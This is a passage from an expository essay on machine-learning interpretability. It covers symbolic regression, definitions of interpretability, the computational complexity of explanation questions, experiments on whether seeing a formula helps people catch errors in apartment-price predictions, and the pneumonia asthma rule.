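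Semantic ODE predicts a description of the curve instead of an equation for it. Here it predicts that the concentration climbs to a peak, falls and levels off. Simple graphs show how the time and height of the peak, and the final level, depend on the starting concentration. The program then draws a smooth curve that fits the description. In the first version the final level was slightly off zero, which is biologically wrong. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar set it to exactly zero and retrained the model, and the error after the training period fell by more than half. With the 15-term equation, it would be hard to know which coefficients to change.

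The comparison somewhat favours their model, because they specified in advance that the concentration must fall and level off, but gave SINDy no such information. They would reply that their model is meant to use such knowledge, since a pharmacologist knows how a drug behaves in the body but not which terms belong in its equation. Semantic ODE handles only one changing quantity and cannot predict an oscillation that continues indefinitely. Kacprzyk's doctoral thesis, *Transparent machine learning for scientific modelling beyond closed-form equations* (2026), extends the approach to several quantities at once and to fixed characteristics, which in medicine could include a patient's age or weight.

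## Physical laws: does interpretability lie in the equation or in its reader?

Much of the faith in short equations comes from physics. *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials* (2025) points out that four equations describe classical electrodynamics, then recommends symbolic regression for medicine, autonomous vehicles and finance. But physicists have sometimes used an equation successfully for decades before anyone knew why it held.

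### Kepler and Newton

In 1619 the astronomer Johannes Kepler published a law that relates the time T a planet takes to circle the sun to its average distance a from the sun. With T in years and a in multiples of the Earth's distance, the law is

T² = a³

Kepler's third law is T² = a³, where T is a planet's orbital period in years and a is its average distance from the sun as a multiple of the Earth's. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth, so T² is about 141 and Jupiter takes about 11.9 years to go round. Anyone who can find a square root can use the formula, but Kepler did not know why the planets followed it.

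Isaac Newton supplied the reason almost 70 years later. For a circular orbit, the sun's gravity must equal the force that keeps a planet of mass m moving in a circle:

G × M × m / a² = 4π² × m × a / T²

Here M is the sun's mass and G is a constant. Cancelling m and rearranging gives T² = (4π² / GM) × a³, which is Kepler's law with its constant explained. The derivation also shows that the law changes with the star's mass. Around a star four times as heavy as the sun, a planet at the same distance would orbit in half the time. Kepler's formula would be wrong there, and nobody could tell this from the formula alone. A hospital that adopts a risk formula fitted to another hospital's patients has much the same problem.

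### A short formula or a known mechanism

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, use Kepler's laws to criticise research on symbolic regression and similar methods. They reviewed 16 papers and found that all equated interpretability with sparsity, so a short formula of familiar functions counted as interpretable. Eight also required that a reader be able to see how the output behaves over a wide range of inputs. Only two included the mechanism, or what the terms mean physically.

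One of their counterexamples is an invented formula for a beam fixed at one end. A force F on the free end bends the beam by

u = λ₁ × F − λ₂ × F²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants fitted to data. If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the bend grows to 10 at a force of 10 and then shrinks, until at a force of 20 the beam is straight again. An engineer knows that pushing harder does not straighten a beam, and will stop trusting the formula beyond 10. Now suppose that F is hours of study and u is an exam score relative to the average. The equation is the same, but it is much harder to say whether the downturn reflects exhaustion or a bad fit. The engineer caught the error because she knew about beams.

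Rowan and Doostan also argue that a longer formula can be more interpretable than a shorter one. Their long example, taken from the literature, gives the energy stored in a stretched elastic material and contains a logarithm and three exponentials raised to odd powers. Nobody can see at a glance how it behaves, but engineers know what it represents. They contrast it with a hypothetical equation for how a substance spreads through a fluid. Three of its terms describe the familiar processes of transport by the flow, diffusion and reaction. The fourth, the concentration multiplied by the steepness of its slope, is short, but no one knows what process it represents.

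By their definition, a learned model in science is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills in an empirical part of a model derived this way. The energy formula meets the second condition. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. An engineer may take the laws of thermodynamics as given, while a physicist derives them from the motion of molecules.

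This definition makes it hard for a discovery to be both novel and interpretable. If scientists interpret an equation by connecting it to principles they already hold, they cannot interpret a new principle when they first meet it. Newton's contemporary Christiaan Huygens, for example, found gravitational attraction absurd. Rowan and Doostan conclude that programs can find interpretable equations only within "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for work on narrow problems under accepted principles. They still see a use for short formulas, because scientists are more likely to find derivations for them later, as Newton did for Kepler's.

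The beam example is convincing, but the definition is poorly suited to high-stakes decisions. Rowan and Doostan would call the energy formula interpretable even if it were a large neural network, because its role in the theory is clear, yet an engineer could not find a faulty weight by reading it. They also set safety and trust aside as matters for people who apply science. Medicine rarely offers principles from which anyone could derive a risk score. The invented formula for age and lactate would probably fail their test, although a doctor can check in seconds whether its terms have the right signs.

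*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) takes almost the opposite position. It defines interpretability by how well a user can compute, approximate or describe a model, and calls this "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". By this definition, the beam formula and the exam formula are equally interpretable. Rudin had already distinguished understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works in 2019. A judge can read the three CORELS rules and know exactly how the model works without learning anything about why people reoffend.

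### What a model's form makes easy

Rudin says there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability. An interpretable model's form is usually constrained, either to make it "useful to someone" or to match what people know about the domain. She considers one such constraint, sparsity, useful for structured data because people can handle at most 7±2 items at once. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* suggests that formulas with more than 10 or 20 parts may already be hard to follow.

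Other constraints make a model easier to understand without making it short. For example, a developer can require that the predicted risk never falls as lactate rises. This would prevent the sign error in the invented formula. A doctor would also know one important fact about the model, even if the rest is too complicated to follow.

#### Questions that a computer can answer quickly

A model's form also affects how hard it is to compute answers to questions about it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared decision trees, linear models and multilayer neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They call one kind of model more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question for the first kind belongs to an easier class of computing problems.

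Suppose a hospital alarm sounds at 6 points or more. Low blood pressure counts for 4 points, confusion 3, fever 2, a fast pulse 2, and age over 65 counts for 1. A younger patient with low blood pressure, confusion and fever has 9 points. Each finding always adds the same number of points, so removing the largest first shows the fewest findings that would have to change to silence the alarm. Removing low blood pressure lowers the total to 5, so one change is enough. For a linear model with 100 inputs, a computer only has to sort 100 numbers.

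In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so this shortcut fails. There are about 75 million ways to choose five inputs out of 100 and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. Some methods can skip many of these combinations, but no known method is fast for every network.

The same patient's low blood pressure and confusion add up to 7 points, so these two findings determine the decision whatever the others are. Barceló and colleagues call such a set a sufficient reason. Their last question is how many combinations of the unknown findings would set off the alarm. If staff know only that a patient has low blood pressure, the answer is 14 of the 16 combinations of the other four findings.

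| Question about one case | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs settle the decision? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs known, how many combinations of the rest give a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

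A computer can solve any problem in P in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, it can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a list of inputs to change, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample, here a combination of the other inputs that flips the decision. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed set of inputs means answering the question in the row above. #P-complete problems require counting all the solutions. These rankings depend on the conjecture that P differs from NP and a few similar ones, which most computer scientists believe.

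Linear models beat networks on the first three questions but tie with them on counting. However, counting is hard for a linear model only when the weights are long numbers, and even then a computer can approximate the count efficiently. When the weights are small whole numbers, as in most points scores, the computer can count exactly by recording how many combinations produce each total. Neither method works for networks in general. Trees and linear models each beat the other on one question, so neither ranks above the other on these results.

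Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks on a finer scale of difficulty. If a further conjecture holds and the weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

#### Additive models and questions about everyone

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the shortcut for linear models also works for additive models if a computer can find the highest and lowest points of each input's curve, since these determine how far changing that input could move the total. With splines, this takes only some calculus. But the curves may be small neural networks, as in a neural additive model. If the inputs are continuous, finding the smallest change is then NP-complete, just as it is for an ordinary network.

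Dividing each input into a few bins removes the difficulty, because the computer can read the highest and lowest values from a table. Many developers of additive models do this anyway. Cut-offs also make exact SHAP values, the attributions described earlier, harder to calculate. With spline curves, a computer can calculate them quickly for a predicted quantity, but for a yes-or-no decision the problem is #P-complete, because whether an input tips the total over the cut-off depends on the other inputs.

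*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that questions about all patients can be hard to answer even for a linear model. In the hospital alarm, for example, age counts 1 point, so it can affect whether the alarm sounds only if the other findings can add up to exactly 5. They can, since confusion and fever give 3 + 2. With a long list of large weights, checking whether such a sum exists is closely related to the problem about sums that Virgolin and Pissis used to prove symbolic regression NP-hard. A defence lawyer who asks whether a defendant's sex could ever change a score's classification is asking the same type of question.

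#### What the proofs leave out

These are worst-case results about how computing time grows, and many models in courts and hospitals are small. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations, so a computer can answer every question in the table by running a network on all of them. But a linear model with 10,000 inputs is still in the easy class, even though no one could read it. This is a formal version of Lipton's doubt that linear models are always interpretable.

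The results for neural additive models differ even more from human experience. A doctor looking at a plotted curve can usually spot its peak at once. The proof covers curves with a narrow spike that the plot misses. A guarantee has to rule out such spikes, but a doctor may be satisfied without a guarantee.

Barceló and colleagues note that the ranking depends on which questions one picks, and they do not claim to have the right definition of interpretability. Their results are most useful to someone who, like Glenn Rodríguez, wants to know whether correcting one entry would change a decision. But a computer can answer that question only with access to the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability"* therefore treats access and documentation as requirements separate from a model's mathematical form.

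### What the reader can do

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human" and describes three ways to test it. The most demanding test has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding test gives people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output or saying what would have to change to reverse it. The least demanding test uses no people and relies on a stand-in such as formula size, which makes sense only if earlier experiments have validated it.

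By this standard, much of the evidence for symbolic regression comes from the least demanding kind of test. SRBench counts the parts of a formula, and the readability survey by Virgolin and colleagues used simplified tasks. Asking doctors to catch the hypertension formula's false alarms would be the most demanding kind of test. Doshi-Velez and Kim advise researchers to claim no more than their type of test supports.

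They also expect the best model to depend on how much time and expertise the user has. Someone at a bedside needs to understand a prediction quickly, while a scientist may spend hours on it. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one, which is a reason not to reward short formulas automatically. They add that some systems, such as those for sorting mail by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions, need no explanation because mistakes are harmless or long experience has shown that the system works.

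Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose experiments on apartment prices come next, would define interpretability by what users can do with a model, such as predict its output and notice its mistakes.

#### A definition relative to a user

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) turns the dependence on a user into mathematics. If m is the model, h is the user's own reasoning and τ translates the model's terms into the user's, the model is interpretable to that user when

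h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x))

for every case x. Suppose the model receives a lactate of 6 and gives a risk of 60%. The doctor translates the input as "very high lactate" and concludes "high risk". If 60% also translates as "high risk", the two routes agree for this patient. Another user might have no idea what lactate is, and the same model would not be interpretable to him. The paper treats interpretability as a matter of degree and concedes that checking every case is infeasible.

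According to *Evolving Explanations* (2026), even fairly small formulas can be hard for experts who lack a strong mathematical background, so researchers have asked language models to explain formulas in words. A fluent explanation may still misdescribe a term that combines two inputs, and readers may not notice the error. The paper proposes translating the words back into a formula and comparing it with the original. This can catch explanations that misstate the formula, but it can't detect when a reader misunderstands an accurate one.

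#### Understanding for a purpose

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable and that understanding a model depends on a person's background knowledge, interests and available time. No one expects a doctor or parole officer to learn as much about a model as a computer scientist does. A simplified account can therefore be better than an exact one, just as a subway map helps passengers although it distorts the distances between stations.

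Páez takes the ability to answer "what if" questions as a sign of understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, likewise describe understanding in terms of human abilities. But Páez thinks real understanding also requires some knowledge of how the model works, because changing inputs and watching the output in a few trials is a weak basis for generalising. He is right about general conclusions, but a doctor who only wants to know about one patient can rerun the model with different inputs and doesn't need to know how it works.

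Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability should be a goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If other methods achieve those ends, demanding interpretability only narrows the choice of solutions. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of her paper also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who explains an answer by describing which neurons are firing, which may be correct but does not justify the answer.

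Krishnan's comparison concerns neural networks, but it also applies to equations. A defendant told that "three prior offences added 0.6 to your score" has a true account of the calculation, but he can still ask why it should keep him in prison. The Epic sepsis model supports her other point, since outside researchers exposed its failures without seeing the formula. But comparing predictions with outcomes can take months and many patients, while a reader may spot a wrong sign in a published formula immediately. Krishnan's position allows for this advantage, because she does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

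Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a similar approach in medicine and names two purposes that an opaque model may undermine: making sure that the model works for new patients, and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2024) defends interpretable models more strongly, warning that preferring an accurate black box to a less accurate interpretable system may itself be "a form of lethal prejudice". The preference could be lethal if, for instance, doctors ignored good advice from the black box or followed bad advice that they would have questioned in a readable model. Whether doctors behave this way is an empirical question that philosophical argument cannot settle.

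### Form, reader and task

A definition based only on form cannot explain why the engineer has grounds to distrust the beam formula while a reader of the identical exam formula does not. Rowan and Doostan's definition, which is based on mechanism, explains the difference, but it also counts a network that no one can read as interpretable. Users' behaviour matters most for decisions, but it can mislead when people act confidently on a false explanation, such as those Slack and colleagues produced by fooling LIME. Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction task avoids this problem by checking the person's prediction against the model's actual output.

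A relational view combines these positions. The form of a model limits what anyone can read in it, and how much of that a person understands depends on the reader and the task. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) formalizes this view with three conditions. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, these concepts must fully determine the output, and the model may combine them only in ways that the user can reason through.

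The conditions help identify what is wrong with a formula. The equation for thermoelectric materials fails the first condition because its inputs are unnamed numbers from another network. Chen and colleagues' heart-disease formula uses inputs that cardiologists know well, but combines them in nested sines that hardly anyone could reason through. More medical training would not help with that, but a short course on log-odds might be all a doctor needs to use a logistic formula.

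Readers also differ in what they want. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports that Zhou and Danks distinguish between engineers, users and the people affected by a decision, each with their own goals. An engineer who can trace every step of a credit formula may call it interpretable, while a rejected applicant learns from it only that her income counted against her.

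A fair objection is that this makes interpretability too hard to define for regulation. A regulator can check the length of a formula before anyone uses it, but cannot know in advance who will read it or how carefully. One answer is to require both a readable form and a test with the intended readers. The form is worth requiring because even experts cannot read 50,000 weights, although circuit research or repeated runs can answer particular questions about them.

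The test should measure prediction and error detection separately, because they draw on different knowledge. An accountant could calculate every risk from the age and lactate formula correctly without noticing that the minus sign in front of lactate is wrong, an error that a nurse who has forgotten what a logarithm is could spot at once.

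## Apartment prices: does seeing the formula help people catch its errors?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) measured prediction and error detection separately in four experiments with 3,800 workers from the online task site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear formula. The team preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any data. They left the direction of their first error-detection hypothesis open, but they expected people who could see the formula to catch more of its mistakes.

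### Four versions of one model

Every participant saw eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. For some participants the model used only two of these facts, bathrooms and floor area, and for others it used all eight. Some people in each group saw the coefficients, while the rest saw only the predicted price. The two-input formula was:

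price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

To build the eight-input formula, the researchers kept these three numbers and fitted coefficients for the other six facts. Both formulas explained 82% of the variation in prices. With one exception, they used apartments for which the two formulas gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so all four groups saw identical predictions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the model looked on the screen.

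In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each one. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

### A bathroom worth $350,000

The last of the twelve apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives

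3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom instead of three, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The formula adds $700,000 for two bathrooms that take space away from everything else.

The bathroom coefficient works for most apartments, presumably because extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms and a better building. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it has no true price, but the sale prices of two real apartments indicate roughly how far off the formula was. The eleventh apartment, the exception mentioned above, had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input formula valued it at $1.19 million, but it sold for $649,000. A practice apartment with the same floor area, one bedroom and one bathroom sold for $849,000. So the three-bathroom apartment would probably be worth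 well under $1 million.

### The best predictors corrected least

The first experiment gave these averages. The first three rows cover the ten ordinary apartments.

| | Visible, 2 inputs | Visible, 8 inputs | Hidden, 2 inputs | Hidden, 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Distance of own estimate from the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
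| Error of own estimate | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |
| Own estimate for the three-bathroom apartment | $1.48 million | $1.38 million | $1.36 million | $1.25 million |

People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even the people who saw none. The eight-input formula is much shorter than the loan equation, which has 42 inputs, but it was still too long to help these readers predict the model's output.

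Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. In the preregistered comparison between the visible two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one, the difference of $4,000 was not significant. Following the model would have made people more accurate, since its average error on the ten apartments was about $178,000, well below that of any group that used it. People without a model did much worse, with an average error of $331,000.

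On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula gave estimates $120,000 to $130,000 higher than people who saw only the model's price, and so stayed closer to the model's mistaken figure (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). If seeing a formula made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in 1,000. The gap is large in dollars, but seeing a formula accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how far individuals moved from the model's price.

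The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The model's price for the three-bathroom apartment was now about $150,000. With two inputs, people who saw the formula estimated $146,000 and people who did not estimated $132,000. With eight inputs, the estimates were $136,000 and $122,000. The gap was $14,000 in both cases, or about 9% of the model's price.

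Results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent. Seeing a formula did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's price in either experiment, but it was associated with estimates further from the true price in both. The two measures can give different results because the first ignores direction, so an estimate $100,000 above the model's price counts the same as one $100,000 below it.

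In these experiments, success at step 2 of the chain from reading a formula to making better decisions did not ensure success at step 3. The group that best predicted the model's prices lowered its least accurate price by only $20,000.

### Estimating before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments without knowing that a model existed. They then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how much people revised with a standard quantity called weight of advice:

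|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 for the visible two-input formula and 0.60 for the hidden eight-input one, and the difference was again not significant. Another group saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight, 0.61.

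An analysis in the paper's appendix, which compares both visible groups with both hidden groups, complicates this finding. In the third experiment, people who saw coefficients gave the model more weight (p = 0.001), but in the first, the visible groups stayed further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). Seeing a formula may change how much people follow good advice, but these data do not show a consistent direction.

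In the third experiment, people who saw a formula corrected the model on the two unusual apartments about as much as people who did not. In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report that people who saw a formula also corrected it better than those who saw one in the first two experiments. Making an estimate first may have forced people to look at the apartment itself. However, this compares separate experiments, and the third also differed in that participants practised on only three apartments and never had to guess the model's prediction.

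The team collected all the first estimates in advance because of a problem in a smaller trial. There, people had estimated each apartment's price, seen the model and revised their estimate before moving on to the next. Those who saw the two-input formula soon began to make first estimates close to the model's, before seeing its prediction for that apartment, apparently because they had learned the coefficients. That is a benefit of a short formula when it is right, but the same people would also apply its $350,000 per bathroom to an apartment where that figure is wrong.

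### Flagging the unusual apartments

The fourth experiment tested whether people miss the error because they don't notice what is unusual about the apartment. It used only the two-input formula, and its 800 participants were not asked to guess the model's predictions. For two apartments, half of the participants saw a warning that the apartment "has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms", with a request to take this into account. Both had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the second had only 350 square feet.

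| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Formula visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Formula hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Formula visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Formula hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people again gave higher estimates when they saw the formula, about $110,000 higher for each apartment. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to $50,000 for the smaller one, where it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10).

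The warning removed most of the harm from seeing the formula, but people were still not good at catching the error. They valued the larger apartment at $1.27 million on average, probably hundreds of thousands of dollars too high. Both groups stayed much too close to the model's predictions, and this error was larger than the difference between the groups.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until a user requests them. The first two measures don't require a readable formula, so a hospital could use them just as well with a neural network. An automatic detector would also be less reliable than the warning in the experiment, because the experiment's designers already knew which apartments the model had overpriced. The detector would flag some correct predictions and miss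 some wrong ones, and users might learn to ignore it.

### Is information overload the cause?

The researchers propose that people who see a formula suffer from information overload. They think the coefficients take up visual attention, so people look less carefully at the apartment and fail to notice its three bathrooms. They think anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, also contributed in the first two experiments, where participants could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. People with the two-input formula had guessed accurately, so the number they saw was high. People without a formula had guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

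The gap still appeared in the fourth experiment, which had no such guesses, so anchoring on them cannot be the whole explanation. Overload also fits the effect of the warning, which directed people's attention to the rooms, and the results of the group that saw eight coefficients. That group did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices, although the difference in price estimates was small.

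But overload does not seem to explain the failure on the three-bathroom apartment, because eight coefficients did little more damage than two, and two coefficients and a constant are not much to take in. In the first experiment, seeing the formula raised estimates by $120,000 with two inputs and $130,000 with eight. In the second, it raised them by $14,000 with either.

Another explanation is that the formula gives people a reason to accept the price. Someone who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each can account for the $1.5 million, while someone who sees only the total may wonder where it came from. The warning would weaken this effect too, because it gives people a reason to doubt the result. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations because the researchers did not track where participants looked or ask for their reasoning. A simple test would be to ask participants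 afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had. If overload is the cause, people who saw the formula should be less likely to remember.

*What do we even know about interpretability?*, a later paper by Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, gives the second explanation some support. In its experiment, people saw one model in two logically equivalent forms, a points score and a set of "and" and "or" rules. They relied more on the points score and made more costly errors with it. When the researchers replaced its whole-number points with fractional coefficients, which made the score look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules. If overload were the cause, the more complicated display should have made things worse. The result suggests instead that people check a formula less when it looks easy, which would be a problem for points scores such as 2HELPS2B.

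In a related experiment, *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared an interpretable model with a black box while controlling for people's prior beliefs. It also found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them more than the available information justifies. The amount of overreliance varied between models that most researchers would consider equally interpretable.

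### What kind of error, and what kind of black box

The participants were members of the public who were paid a fixed $1.00 to $2.50, however accurate their estimates were. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, and a doctor who may harm a patient has more reason to check carefully. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) have since tested property professionals on real German apartments. The next section covers doctors and data scientists.

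The experiments also tested only one kind of error. Each coefficient in the apartment formula looks sensible alone, but the formula fails on a rare combination of inputs. The results provide little evidence about how people would handle other kinds of error, such as a wrong minus sign in front of lactate, which is visible in the formula itself, or a wrong entry among the inputs, like the one Glenn Rodríguez found.

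These results weaken one argument for published risk scores, that a judge who has the formula can at least see which factors it leaves out. Participants with the two-input formula could see that it left out the number of bedrooms, which was shown on their screen. Psychologists call this a "broken leg" problem, after the example of a model that predicts how often someone goes to the cinema but has no data on the leg that person has just broken. People who know about the leg should override the model. In the first two experiments, however, participants who had the two-input formula made the smallest correction.

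The researchers found the error easily. They designed the unusual apartments by looking at the bathroom coefficient and asking when it would go wrong, which they note would have been harder with a black box. They had time and were looking for a weakness, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another. La Cava and colleagues did a similar search when they investigated the calcium term in their own hypertension formula. An institution that adopts a formula because people can check it should therefore have someone test it on unusual cases before anyone uses it, rather than count on users to catch the errors later.

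The black box in these experiments was the same linear formula with its coefficients hidden. The team chose this because a real network would have made different predictions, and they could not have told whether people were reacting to the predictions or to the display. Participants couldn't tell what produced the prices, so they would presumably have treated a network with the same outputs the same way. But a real network might have valued the three-bathroom apartment correctly, or made a stranger mistake that was easier or harder to notice. The experiments therefore show how people respond to seeing a formula instead of only its output, but not whether they make better decisions with an equation than with a network.

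### Follow-up studies

The original team ran both experiments that reproduced the main result, the second and the fourth. Later studies by other researchers mostly measure whether people follow a readable model, and few include a planted error for them to find. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), a study of chatbots that explain models, notes that evidence on whether explanations help users identify errors is still limited.

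In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. About half saw the curves of an additive model, and the others got the same model without the curves. Among the participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% chose it after seeing its curves and 60.2% chose it without seeing them, a difference that could easily be chance. The average forecast was off by 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without, a difference that was also not significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit.

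Being able to adjust the model's forecasts mattered more. When people could change the forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not change the forecasts. Participants saw the curves only once, before they started forecasting, and may have forgotten or never studied them.

Seeing a model's formula can also make people trust it too little. In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) gave participants identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much of the algorithm participants could see. Participants who thought an algorithm was too simple used its advice less.

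In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) observed something similar at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each store with recommendations from one of two models. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the readable model was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, while the other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. Employees overruled the readable model more often, which led to more empty shelves and lower revenue when the two models performed about equally well. In interviews, employees described stories they had built to explain the readable model's recommendations, and DeStefano and colleagues conclude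 that employees overestimated how well they understood the processes involved.

Unlike the apartment experiments, this one used a complicated black box. But the two models differed in more than complexity. They also gave different recommendations, and employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. That may be why employees trusted it, and they might have trusted the three-week average just as much if the same colleagues had tested it.

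## Pneumonia risk: what doctors and data scientists find in readable models

In the 1990s, a group of medical researchers found a dangerous error in one of their models. They had time to study the models, unlike the participants in the apartment experiments. Their discovery is now the best-known success for readable models in medicine.

### The asthma rule

The researchers, led from the University of Pittsburgh, wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment costs much less and most patients find it more comfortable, but sending the wrong patient home can be fatal. The researchers had the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of these patients died. The researchers trained several kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

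*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the methods, a program that searches the records for if-then rules. One rule predicts low risk for a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. When rules disagree about a patient, the program adds up the strength of the rules on each side and uses the prediction with the larger total. The group's ideal was a model that used only a few findings and that a physician could work out on paper.

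The program also lets users specify how much worse one kind of error is than the other. With both errors weighted equally, the rules classified 99% of the test patients as low-risk. They were correct for about 90% of patients, but 422 of those classified as low-risk died. The researchers then counted each such death 30 times as heavily as a survivor wrongly classified as high-risk. With this weighting, the rules classified only 35% of patients as low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died, a death rate that met the clinicians' target of about 1%.

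*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program had learned an alarming rule, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern in the records was real. Doctors considered these patients especially vulnerable and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

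A hypothetical example shows why the rule is dangerous. Suppose that 20 of every 100 asthma patients would die with ordinary care, but intensive care saves 14 of them. The records would then show 6 deaths per 100 asthma patients, compared with 11 per 100 for all patients. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that an asthma patient will probably survive. But if a doctor sends the patient home because of that prediction, the patient loses the intensive care that made survival likely.

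*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) openly assumes that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The whole project depended on this assumption because the records covered only patients whom hospitals had admitted. A trial that sent severely ill patients home at random would have tested it, but would have been unethical. The assumption was false for asthma patients.

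Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among the program's inputs but do not mention the asthma rule. The story comes from Caruana, who worked on the original project and published this account about 20 years later.

### Why the researchers set the network aside

The group had also trained neural networks, which Caruana and colleagues describe as its most accurate models. They were trained on the same records, so they had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers could have fixed that, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients. They worried more about similar patterns that no one had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might associate pregnancy with lower risk and recommend sending them home.

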